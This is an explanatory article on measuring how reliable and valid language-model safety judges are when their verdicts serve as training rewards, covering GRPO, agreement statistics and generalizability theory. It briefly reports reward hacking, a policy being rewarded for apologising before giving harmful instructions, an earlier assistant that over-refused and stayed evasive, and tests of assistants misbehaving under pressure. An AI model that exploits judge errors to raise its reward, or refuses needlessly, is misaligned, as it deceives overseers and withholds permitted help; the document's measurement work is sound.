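# Measuring whether language model judges used as safety rewards are reliable and valid

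## What is a safety judge, and how does its verdict become a reward?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text. After this stage, a model may answer harmful requests, such as one for a poison recipe, as readily as harmless ones. Developers then train it further to decline dangerous requests or answer only the harmless part of them. This training needs a signal that separates harmful responses from harmless ones. At first, people provided this signal by reading and comparing responses. Increasingly, it comes from a safety judge, a language model or trained classifier that labels or scores a response for harmfulness. The training software turns the judge's output into a reward, a number that the training tries to raise.

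Most of the appeal of a safety judge is its speed and price. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained two small open models this way. A single run produced 76,800 responses in about six hours, and the judge's verdicts cost roughly two dollars. No group of human annotators could judge that many responses nearly as quickly or cheaply. But a wrong verdict produces a reward just as a right one does, so the trained model also learns from the judge's mistakes. Anyone who wants to use such a judge has to find out how consistent its verdicts are, and whether they track harm or something that tends to accompany it.

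### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a general-purpose language model given a question about harm. Lee and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as one of their judges. They instructed it to decide whether a response contains content that "meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property, or society", to ignore any claims in the response about its own safety, and to answer yes or no. Their main judge, a commercial product named Jev, received nearly the same question but returned only a probability that the answer was yes.

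A guard classifier is a language model fine-tuned to sort prompts or responses into safe and unsafe. Examples include Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. Companies built such models mainly to filter live chatbots, and their use as rewards came later. The classifier learns its definition of harm from labelled examples, so a developer cannot change that definition by rewriting a sentence. Results also depend on how researchers treat the classifier's labels. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "Controversial", which Lee and colleagues counted as safe, so they measured only clear harm.

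The remaining kind is a grader that applies written rules. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, split OpenAI's content rules into small yes-or-no propositions, such as whether the response refuses, contains a short apology, or criticises the user. They did this because language models answered such narrow questions more accurately than they applied a long policy all at once. Average accuracy on the propositions ranged from 44% for the smallest grader, worse than a coin toss, to 94% for the largest. The 94% is somewhat inflated, since the researchers measured it on the same 518 hand-labelled responses they had used to tune the grader's instructions. A later OpenAI model goes back to applying a long policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the model takes a developer's written policy and the content, reasons step by step,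 and then issues a decision.

### One prompt, eight responses

In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a score, called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Researchers call the program the policy. Here the policy is the language model being trained, and an action is a whole response.

Take a prompt that asks how to get into a neighbour's email account. In the set-up of Lee and colleagues, the policy writes eight responses to each prompt. Suppose that five are refusals, two give plain instructions, and one apologises and then gives the same instructions anyway. The judge labels the two plain ones harmful and passes the other six. A simple reward pays 1 for a pass and 0 for a harmful label. (Most of the runs by Lee and colleagues used a graded version, one minus the judge's probability of harm. For harmless prompts they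 penalised refusal instead, since a policy that refused everything would otherwise collect full marks.)

What the rewards do next depends on the algorithm. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO grades on a curve. It subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, and the result is the response's advantage:

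Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₈)) / sd(r₁, …, r₈)

In the example, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passed response gets an advantage of +0.58 and each flagged one gets −1.73. The update makes the passed responses more likely and the flagged ones less likely. The response that apologizes but still gives the instructions gets +0.58, the same as the refusals.

Comparing responses within a group can make such a mistake larger. Had the judge flagged seven responses and passed only the apologetic one, that response would have received an advantage of +2.65, because GRPO rewards standing out from the group. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. With 0-or-1 rewards on Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues found this in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, compared with 70–75% with the graded reward. The textbook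 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO runs tend to sample many responses per prompt because the advantages depend on comparison within the group. DeepSeek used 64 in its original experiments.

The full quantity that GRPO maximises has two further parts, both of which hold the policy back:

average over i of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ) − β·KL(policy ‖ reference)

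The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of a response under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. In practice, the software computes this ratio for each token (a word or piece of a word). Clipping removes any gain from pushing the ratio outside a set range (0.8 to 1.2 for Lee and colleagues), which limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy.

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves over the whole run. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and GRPO computes it between the policy and a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. For each token the estimate is x − log x − 1, where x is the reference copy's probability for that token divided by the policy's. The estimate is zero where the two probabilities agree and positive everywhere else.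 According to *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is meant to limit over-optimization of the reward model. Its strength is set by the coefficient β. DeepSeek set β to 0.04 in that work and to 0.001 for its later reasoning model, where, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports, it also replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, which lets the policy keep drifting. The penalty depends only on distance, so a short step towards harmful text that the judge passes is penalized no more than an equally short step towards a better refusal.

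### How AI verdicts replaced human ones

This training loop was in use before language models served as judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two responses, and engineers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model gives each response a score R and estimates the probability that people prefer response A to response B as σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

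A reward can track something besides harmlessness even when humans supply the labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier Anthropic assistant that often refused controversial questions and, after an objectionable request, could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The paper traces this behavior to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts.

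The alternative was to have a model do the labelling. Given a harmful prompt, two responses and one principle from a short written list, the model picked the response that better fitted the principle. A preference model learned from these picks and from human labels for helpfulness, and its score became the reward. The evidence that a model could do the labelling was a test of 438 comparisons, on which larger models that reasoned step by step did nearly as well as preference models trained on human labels.

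Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, kept human annotators but asked them about harm and helpfulness separately. Annotators checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it fell into none of them. The researchers used these labels to train a cost model whose score is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. The score can therefore classify a single response as well as rank two, whereas a preference score can only rank them, even if both are harmful. Training then maximised helpfulness subject to a limit on average cost, with a weight on cost that was adjusted automatically as the policy's measured harmfulness changed.

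In *Constitutional AI*, the labelling model's verdict reached the policy through the preference model. Mu and colleagues removed that stage. They added the grader's answers, each multiplied by a fitted weight, directly to a helpfulness reward during reinforcement learning, because detail in the rules can get lost when a preference model has to learn them from examples. A month later, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) described training with a judge that is given the text of the safety policy. The judge filters the examples that the model being trained first learns to imitate, then supplies reward during reinforcement learning.

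### What laboratories do now

OpenAI's method for GPT-5 builds on deliberative alignment. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward as r = h × s, where h is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1 and s is a safety score from 0 (severe or definite violation) to 1 (full compliance with the written policy). A response with s = 0 gets no reward however useful it is, and a polite refusal that offers alternatives can still get a good h. But if a harmful response wrongly gets s = 1, its reward is its full helpfulness score, so a detailed answer to a dangerous question may well get a higher reward than a refusal.

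DeepSeek's approach is closer to a guard classifier. For *DeepSeek-R1*, it trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. That model's input includes the policy's reasoning as well as its final answer, whereas OpenAI's reward for GPT-5 depends only on the prompt and final answer. DeepSeek also limited its use of model-based rewards, adding preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning. It had found that longer exposure to them may lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its measured reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

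Judges also select training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which a language model judge filtered about 10,000 transcripts, keeping those in which the assistant had passed up an opportunity to misbehave. Although these transcripts met the judge's criterion, training on them cut misbehaviour in similar test scenarios only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant explained its values cut it to about 3%.

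Models seem to vary in how much of their safety comes from reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares finished versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses). Both scored similarly on safety tests. The researchers warn against extending this result to other model families, and many of the tests relied on automated raters. If the result holds, a faulty judge could do as much damage by selecting training examples as by giving rewards.

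### Missed harm and false alarm

A yes-or-no verdict can be wrong in two ways, and as a reward each has its own effect.

| | Judge labels it harmful | Judge passes it as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Response is harmful | Correct verdict, low reward | Missed harm, high reward |
| Response is harmless | False alarm, low reward | Correct verdict, high reward |

Missed harm is a harmful response that the judge labels safe. The judge therefore rewards it, which trains the policy to produce harmful text. The missed-harm rate is the share of all harmful responses that the judge labels safe. A false alarm is a harmless response that the judge labels harmful, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all harmless responses that the judge labels harmful. False alarms penalize good answers and can push the policy towards needless refusal.

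The separate denominators matter because a single accuracy figure can nearly hide a judge's failure to catch harmful responses. On WildGuardTest, a collection of responses with human labels, Lee and colleagues found that Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and confidently flagged no harmless ones. Those 30 are 11% of the harmful responses but under 2% of all 1,609 responses in the collection. Using the table also requires knowing the true labels, and when two people labelled 200 responses from late in training for the same study, they agreed only modestly beyond chance.

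"False positive" can mean opposite errors in different papers. Papers on verifiers, which are programs or models that check whether an answer is correct, generally count acceptance as the positive result, so their false positive is a bad response that was accepted, which in safety terms is missed harm. Papers on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to provoke harmful output, usually count harm as the positive result, so their false positive is a false alarm. Google DeepMind follows the red-teaming usage when it cautions that many of its raters' positives on user conversations are probably false. It helps to check that two published false-positive rates describe the same error before comparing them.

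### Why a reward asks more of a judge than a benchmark does

Errors also differ in whether they repeat. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) use a distinction from social science measurement theory between random error, which is a problem of reliability, and systematic error, which is a problem of validity. Suppose we ask the judge ten times, with small changes to the wording of the question, about the response that apologises and then explains how to break into the email account. If the verdicts split five and five, the judge is unreliable on this response. If it passes the response all ten times, it is reliable but wrong, perhaps because its verdict depends on the apology and not on the instructions. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which adding an apology to an unsafe prompt could change a safety judge's verdict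 to harmless.

When a judge scores a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items, each wrong verdict affects only one item, whether the error is random or systematic. When its verdicts are used as rewards in training, a judge that systematically favors a pattern it shouldn't will reward the policy every time the policy produces that pattern, and each reward makes the pattern more common.

A benchmark scores a fixed set of responses, but during training the policy writes new ones at every step, and each update moves it towards whatever the judge passed. A judge's accuracy before training therefore describes responses that the policy is becoming less likely to write. Lee and colleagues criticize earlier evaluations of judges like Jev for scoring fixed outputs, which could not have revealed a failure that appears only under optimization. *DeepSeekMath* notes more generally that an old reward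 model may not be good enough to supervise the current policy, and tries retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs, mixed with 10% older data.

Developers can also change the material being judged. Kutasov and colleagues filtered their transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, and it did even worse than the language model judge. They attribute this to the preference model being poorly calibrated for the setting. Anthropic's safety training up to then had consisted almost entirely of chat, while these transcripts showed an assistant pursuing its own goal under pressure.

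DeepSeek avoided the problem for mathematics and code by not using neural reward models. Instead, a program compares the answer with the known solution or runs the code against test cases. No such program exists for harm, so *DeepSeek-R1* went back to a trained model there.

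## What do agreement statistics show about a judge?

Since no program can check a response for harm, developers usually compare a safety judge's verdicts with the labels human annotators gave the same responses. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 responses, 60 are harmful. The judge flags 30 of those 60 and 20 of the 940 harmless ones.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30 | 30 | 60 |
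| Harmless | 20 | 920 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of responses on which the judge and the labels match. Here it is (30 + 920) / 1,000, or 95%, even though the judge's missed-harm rate is 50%. Used as a reward, this judge would give full marks to half of the harmful responses. A program that passed every response would reach 94% agreement.

### Correcting for chance

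Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cohen calculated chance agreement by assuming that each rater keeps their own overall rate of each label but assigns the labels at random. In the example, the judge labels 5% of responses harmful and the annotators label 6% harmful. By chance, both would label 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.3% of responses harmful and 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3% safe, so pₑ is 0.896. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or about 0.52, compared with 0 for the program that passes everything.

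Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if labels were drawn at random from a single pool of both raters' labels. In the example, that gives 1 − 0.050/0.104, again about 0.52. The two coefficients almost always give similar values when there are two raters and the labels have no order. Alpha is more useful when there are several raters, or when the labels form a scale on which small disagreements should count for less than large ones. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) uses several of these statistics to compare models' ratings of text with human ratings. The two best models matched the human ratings 79% of the time. Across the models tested, kappa was only 0.34 to 0.44, while alpha was 0.35 to 0.42 when all disagreements counted equally and 0.49 to 0.60 when small ones counted for less.

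Statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different pₑ. Gwet reasoned that raters guess only on hard cases, so chance agreement should be small when almost everything belongs to one class. With two labels, pₑ is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' shares of "harmful" labels. In the example, π is 0.055 and pₑ is about 0.10, so AC1 is 0.94, the same score that the program that passes everything gets.

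Researchers disagree about which agreement coefficient suits skewed data. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports AC1 instead of kappa because its label sets are deliberately skewed, and kappa can be very low on such sets even when raters nearly always agree. That choice is reasonable for this study, which aimed to show that annotators agreed about which of two answers was better. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of judges for chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis, uses kappa on the ground that it is robust to imbalance. Its three judges had kappas of 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75 against the human consensus, and kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

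We can check this dispute using the invented judge. Suppose it always misses 50% of harmful responses and always flags 2.1% of harmless ones, and only the share of harmful responses varies.

| Share harmful | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 20% | 88% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| 6% | 95% | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| 1% | 97% | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
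| 0.1% | 98% | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

Kappa depends on how common harm is, so its values can't be compared directly between studies with different rates of harm. The judge is the same in every row, but kappa falls as harm gets rarer because a larger share of the judge's flags are wrong. At 1% harm, 1,000 responses yield 5 correct flags and about 21 false alarms. AC1 has the opposite fault, since it rises towards 1 as the harmful responses, the ones that matter, become too few to affect it. Anyone monitoring a training run that makes harm rarer will see kappa drop even though the judge is no worse than before.

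### Youden's index and the choice between judges

Youden's index, J, is one minus the missed-harm rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the invented judge it is 1 − 0.50 − 0.02, or 0.48. Because each rate has its own denominator, J does not depend on how common harm is.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that a judge that will be used to compare models should be chosen by its J. If one model's true harm rate is 10 points above another's, a judge with the same error rates on both will report a gap of J × 10 points, which is 4.8 points for the invented judge. They describe two judges at Meta tested on 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated a policy. The first missed 20 violations (24%) and wrongly flagged 15% of acceptable responses. The second missed 36 (43%) and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge has higher accuracy (90% to 85%) and higher kappa (0.42 to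 0.38, calculated from the same counts), but the first has higher J (0.61 to 0.49). Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges exactly as J does. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, picking by balanced accuracy found the judge that was best at ranking models 75% of the time, against 68% for plain accuracy.

J treats a percentage point of missed harm and a percentage point of false alarms as equally bad, but a developer training a model on dangerous topics may not. It is therefore better to publish both rates, with J as a summary. No coefficient calculated from the four counts can distinguish random misses from systematic ones. A judge that misses 30 scattered harmful responses has the same table as one that misses exactly the 30 that open with an apology.

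### How large the gap is for current judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest audit so far, ran 21 judge models from nine providers on three collections of test items, producing about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where experts had said which of two chatbot answers they preferred, raw agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points above kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.51, with 85% raw agreement. The average gap was 24 points on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the objectively correct answer, and 10 points on RewardBench, a set of preferred and rejected answers.

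Chance explains only part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If the three labels (first answer better, second better, tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be about 33%, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Norman and colleagues report about 0.48. Ties probably explain the rest, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, while the kappa seems to include them. If experts called a quarter of the pairs ties and the judge never did, 85% agreement on the remaining pairs would be 64% on all of them, and kappa would be 0.42. The paper also gets the effect of label balance backwards. Chance agreement falls when labels are evenly spread and rises when they are lopsided, reaching 90% in the 1,000-response example.

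None of this tested judgments of harm, so we can't assume the 34-to-41-point gap applies to safety judges. Rankings also changed with the test. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but second to last on JudgeBench. A judge can also be consistent and still be badly biased. When Norman and colleagues repeated the test, Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts (0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect), yet of all 21 judges it had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position.

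### When the annotators disagree

Collot and colleagues also object that kappa treats the judge and the labels as two equal raters. They argue that if the labels are the truth, there is no need to correct for chance agreement. This is a fair point about questions with known answers, but harm labels come from people, who disagree about harm, as the two annotators in the Jev study did.

Even a few wrong labels can distort a measurement of missed harm. Suppose the annotators in the example correctly label all 60 harmful responses but also mark 10 of the 940 harmless ones as harmful, an error rate of about 1%. A perfect judge would pass those ten, so it would be scored as missing 10 of 70 harmful responses, or 14%.

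The usual remedy is to collect several labels per response and keep the majority. This removes some careless errors, but it counts a 3–2 split the same as a unanimous vote. Majority voting also cannot help when the question has more than one defensible answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. A single rater may think that both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable labels for a comment, depending on its context or on how one reads the instructions, but a form that allows only one answer forces the rater to pick.

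When raters must label a comment either "toxic" or "not toxic" and 60% pick "toxic", it may be that 60% are sure the comment is toxic and 40% are sure it isn't. It may also be that 20% are sure it is toxic, while the other 80% find both answers reasonable and split evenly between them. The recorded labels look the same in both cases, even though nobody in the second case has ruled out "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that no number of these forced choices can distinguish the two cases unless raters are told what to do when both answers seem reasonable.

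This affects which judge a developer chooses, because models and people may break these internal ties differently. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a judge by its agreement with forced-choice labels could lead to one that performed up to 31% worse than the judge chosen by their own method, which asks raters to mark every label they find reasonable. The size of that figure is somewhat uncertain because the data sets held only forced choices from humans, so the researchers had to assume a range of values for how often people would have accepted the other label. They could measure this directly for the models, and found large differences between judges.

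Their first recommendation, which takes little effort, is to tell raters how to resolve doubtful cases or to add a clearly defined "maybe" option. For a safety reward, the rule might be to count a response as harmful if it is harmful on any reasonable reading. Where forced-choice labels already exist, they found that about 100 items labelled both ways recovered most of the benefit.

Disagreement between annotators also limits how high a judge can be expected to score, so it is natural to compare the judge's score with how often people agree with each other. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models uphold research integrity, had three people label 1,000 responses. Pairs of annotators agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of them, with kappas of 0.85 to 0.89. The study then compared each judge with the human consensus, which makes the judge look better than it is because a consensus is less noisy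 than a single person's labels. For example, if annotators each get a yes-or-no label right 90% of the time, with independent errors, two of them agree 82% of the time. An equally accurate judge, whose errors are also independent, would agree with the majority of three annotators 88% of the time and would wrongly appear more reliable than a human.

A fair comparison between a judge and human annotators holds out each annotator in turn. The researcher compares that person's labels with the majority of the others, then compares the judge's verdicts with the same majority. If the judge does as well as the held-out annotators, it can replace one of them, but it may still share their mistakes. In *SciIntBench*, the two judge models agreed with each other on 96.3% of about 20,500 responses, a higher rate than any two humans reached on the responses they labeled. Higher agreement alone does not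 make the judges more accurate than the humans.

### Recovering the true harm rate

A judge with known error rates can still give a good estimate of how much harm a model produces. The share of responses it flags is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

flag rate = (true harm rate) × (1 − missed-harm rate) + (1 − true harm rate) × (false-alarm rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which its two authors published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

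true harm rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / J

In the example, the corrected estimate is (0.0500 − 0.0213) / 0.4787 = 0.060, which matches the 60 harmful responses in 1,000. If the judge then flags 3% of responses from a later version of the model, the corrected estimate is 1.8%, so a fall of 2 points in the flag rate corresponds to a fall of about 4 points in the rate of harm. Even if the model produced no harmful responses, false alarms would keep the flag rate at about 2.1%.

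The correction depends on accurate error rates, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty in those rates as well as in the flags. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that dividing by J also makes the estimate's variance grow as 1/J², which is a factor of more than four for the invented judge.

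A worse problem arises when error rates measured on one model's outputs are applied to another's. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade two smaller models' answers to biology exam questions, and its J was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In a comparison of this kind, correcting both scores with the same error rates made the better model look worse, and the confidence interval excluded the true difference. The same problem can arise when comparing a policy before and after training, because training changes the model. If the invented policy still produces 6% harmful responses after training, but in a style that the judge misses 80% of the time, the judge flags 3.2% of responses, and the old error rates turn this into an estimated harm rate of 2.2%. Harm appears to have fallen by almost two thirds, although the true rate is unchanged. Experiments are needed to establish whether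 judges really lose accuracy on changed outputs, but the correction cannot reveal such a loss without new human labels.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build a pass-or-fail test on the same equation. A developer sets a limit a on the harm rate, say 10%, and wants no more than a 5% chance of passing a model that is at or over the limit. A model exactly at the limit would get flags on a′ = 0.9 × 2.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.9% of its responses. It would be rash to pass everything below 6.9%, because the error rates are themselves estimates. So the test lowers the pass mark:

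pass mark = a′ − 1.645 × √( a′(1 − a′)/N + a²·m(1 − m)/n₁ + (1 − a)²·f(1 − f)/n₀ )

N is the number of responses that only the judge has labelled. The missed-harm rate m is estimated from n₁ human-labelled harmful responses, and the false-alarm rate f from n₀ human-labelled harmless ones. With the example's figures and N = 10,000, the pass mark is 5.6%. Nearly two thirds of the variance under the square root comes from having only 60 human-labelled harmful responses, and having the judge label more responses would not reduce that part.

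They also derive when the judge is worth using in the first place. With R as the model's true harm rate, the test with the judge has more power than a test on the human labels alone only if

J² > [ a²·m(1 − m)/R + (1 − a)²·f(1 − f)/(1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ]

For the invented judge, with R at 6%, the left side is 0.23 and the right side is 1.06, so the judge clearly fails. The developer would do better to ignore the judge and test the 1,000 human labels directly. A judge that missed 10% of harm and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless responses would qualify, with 0.79 on the left and 0.42 on the right.

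Feng and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot responses broadly matched the theory. A rival method, prediction-powered inference, usually had more statistical power than theirs. It starts from the harm rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates on the unlabelled and labelled responses. Fiedler also found that it degraded less as J fell, though it needs human labels for each model under test. Feng and colleagues chose their approach because it exposes the judge's two error rates. They caution that its approximations become less precise when failures are rare, and that it treats the human labels as truth, which is hard to defend for safety.

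### How many harmful responses a test needs

Only 60 of the 1,000 responses can be used to estimate the hypothetical judge's missed-harm rate, which measures the error that matters most. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is therefore wide, from about 37% to 63%.

Suppose that a much better judge makes no misses at all. If its true missed-harm rate were q, the chance of seeing no misses in n harmful responses would be (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

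upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For n = 300, the limit is 0.99%. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation for a different error, in which a judge prefers one of two identical answers. This error did not occur in 102 trials, which puts the upper limit on its rate at 2.9%.

Finding 300 harmful responses is expensive because annotators have to read about 5,000 random responses when 6% are harmful, and 30,000 when 1% are. If the judge misses one of the 300, the upper confidence limit on its miss rate rises to about 1.6%. Getting it back under 1% would take roughly 470 harmful responses in total, with no further misses. The developer can't save money by having people check only the responses the judge flagged, because every harmful response it missed is among those it passed.

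Fewer labels can be enough for other purposes, such as estimating how well a judge's graded scores correlate with human ones. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) does this by drawing 20 random subsets of the responses and picking the one on which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to that agreement over the whole set. People then label only that subset. This cut the average error of the estimate by 18.7% compared with random selection. But the method uses other models in place of people to choose the subset, so a mistake that all the models share would not affect the choice. The 3/n limit also doesn't apply to a subset chosen this way, because it requires a random sample.

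The limit also assumes that the 300 responses are independent. Ten answers to each of 30 prompts provide less information than answers to 300 different prompts. It holds only for the mix of harms in the sample. In a larger test by Usami and colleagues, one judge passed their overall threshold for choosing the better answer but chose correctly in only 58 of the 154 pairs that tested precise instruction-following. A developer who wants the 1% limit separately for weapons, fraud and self-harm needs about 300 harmful responses of each kind.

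## How much of a score comes from the judge, the wording of its instructions and chance?

Missed-harm rates, kappa and Youden's index all require human labels. A developer can measure a judge's reliability without them by changing conditions that should not affect the scores, such as which model does the judging or how its instructions are worded, and seeing how much the scores change. This test does not show whether the scores track harm.

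Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, divides the variation in scores among its sources. Language testers have long used it to find out how much a candidate's mark depends on the examiner, the task or the day.

### Taking one score apart

Consider again the response that apologises and then explains how to get into a neighbour's email account. Suppose a judge puts the probability that it is harmful at 0.30. The average score over all responses, judges and wordings is 0.20. This response averages 0.65 over every judge and wording that the developer would accept, which is 0.45 above the overall average. This judge generally scores responses 0.05 higher than other judges do, but it is unusually lenient with this one, by 0.35, perhaps because of the apology. The remaining −0.05 comes from the wording and chance, so the score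 is 0.20 + 0.45 + 0.05 − 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30.

In this theory, the object of measurement is whatever the scores are supposed to tell apart, here the response. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the judge model, the wording of its instructions or the particular run. The 0.05 that the judge adds to every response's score is its severity. Its unusual leniency towards this response is an interaction, written response × judge.

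With a single score only the total is visible. To estimate the parts, a researcher has several judges score the same responses under several wordings, more than once each. Generalizability theorists call this a G-study. Its output is a set of variance components, one for each source:

variance of a score = response + judge + wording + response × judge + response × wording + judge × wording + residual

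The signal is the part of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses. Scoring each combination of response, judge and wording more than once makes it possible to tell a stable odd reaction from chance, as the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* explains. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) points out that a paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different instrument, so its effect should not be counted in the wording component.

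A second calculation, the D-study, uses the components to predict how reliable scores would be under a design that nobody has run yet. Averaging over n_j judges, n_w wordings and n_r runs shrinks each error by the number of conditions it varies over:

relative error = (response × judge)/n_j + (response × wording)/n_w + residual/(n_j · n_w · n_r)

absolute error = relative error + judge/n_j + wording/n_w + (judge × wording)/(n_j · n_w)

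Relative error covers whatever changes the order of the responses. Absolute error also includes whatever moves them all up or down together. Each has its own coefficient, running from 0 to 1:

generalizability coefficient = response / (response + relative error)

dependability coefficient = response / (response + absolute error)

The first suits scores used to rank responses, and the second suits scores that a developer will compare with a fixed limit, where a severe judge can put responses on the wrong side.

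Kishore uses simulated ratings to show how much a reliability estimate depends on which facets (model, wording or run) it includes. In the simulation, three models rated 120 emails in which language learners ask a professor for more time. Each model rated each email five times under each of four wordings. Repeated runs of one model under one wording agreed closely, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93. For that same set-up, the generalizability coefficient was 0.74 and the dependability coefficient 0.67, because the three models ordered the emails differently, which can't be detected by rerunning one model. Running one model five times raised the generalizability coefficient only to 0.78, while running three models once each raised it to 0.87 with fewer calls. These numbers follow from the variances Kishore put into the simulation, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence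 about real models.

### What Messing found in a safety benchmark

The closest evidence on real models and real safety judgments comes from Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Messing collected four chatbots' answers to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, which paid Messing's salary for the work. Three judge models then labeled the 141 responses safe or unsafe, with several wordings of their instructions and repeated runs. The judges called 94% of the responses safe. Most of the variance came from the other 6%, borderline cases in which the judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate.

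| Source | Share of the variance of the benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Judge (overall severity) | 43.8% |
| Response, within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Response × judge | 16.7% |
| Wording × judge | 12.4% |
| Wording | under 0.5% |
| Chance differences between runs | under 0.5% |

The three terms that involve the judge add up to 73%. Leaving out any one of the three judges kept that total between 68% and 83%, so no single unusual model explains it. The figure for wording is tiny because rewording the instructions had almost no effect on average. However, rewording made some judges stricter and others more lenient, which the 12.4% above reflects.

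Messing's D-study compared 360 possible designs. Going from one judge and one wording to three of each would cut the standard error of the average by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings, three judges and eight runs would cost 120 times as much as the original and reduce the error by only another 5%. Adding responses while keeping one judge can make matters worse, because the confidence interval narrows around that judge's own average score. Messing also had three judge models use five wordings to score matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. Confidence intervals built from one judge and one wording should have covered the average across all judges and wordings 95% of the time, but with 2,000 matches per sample they did so only 78% of the time.

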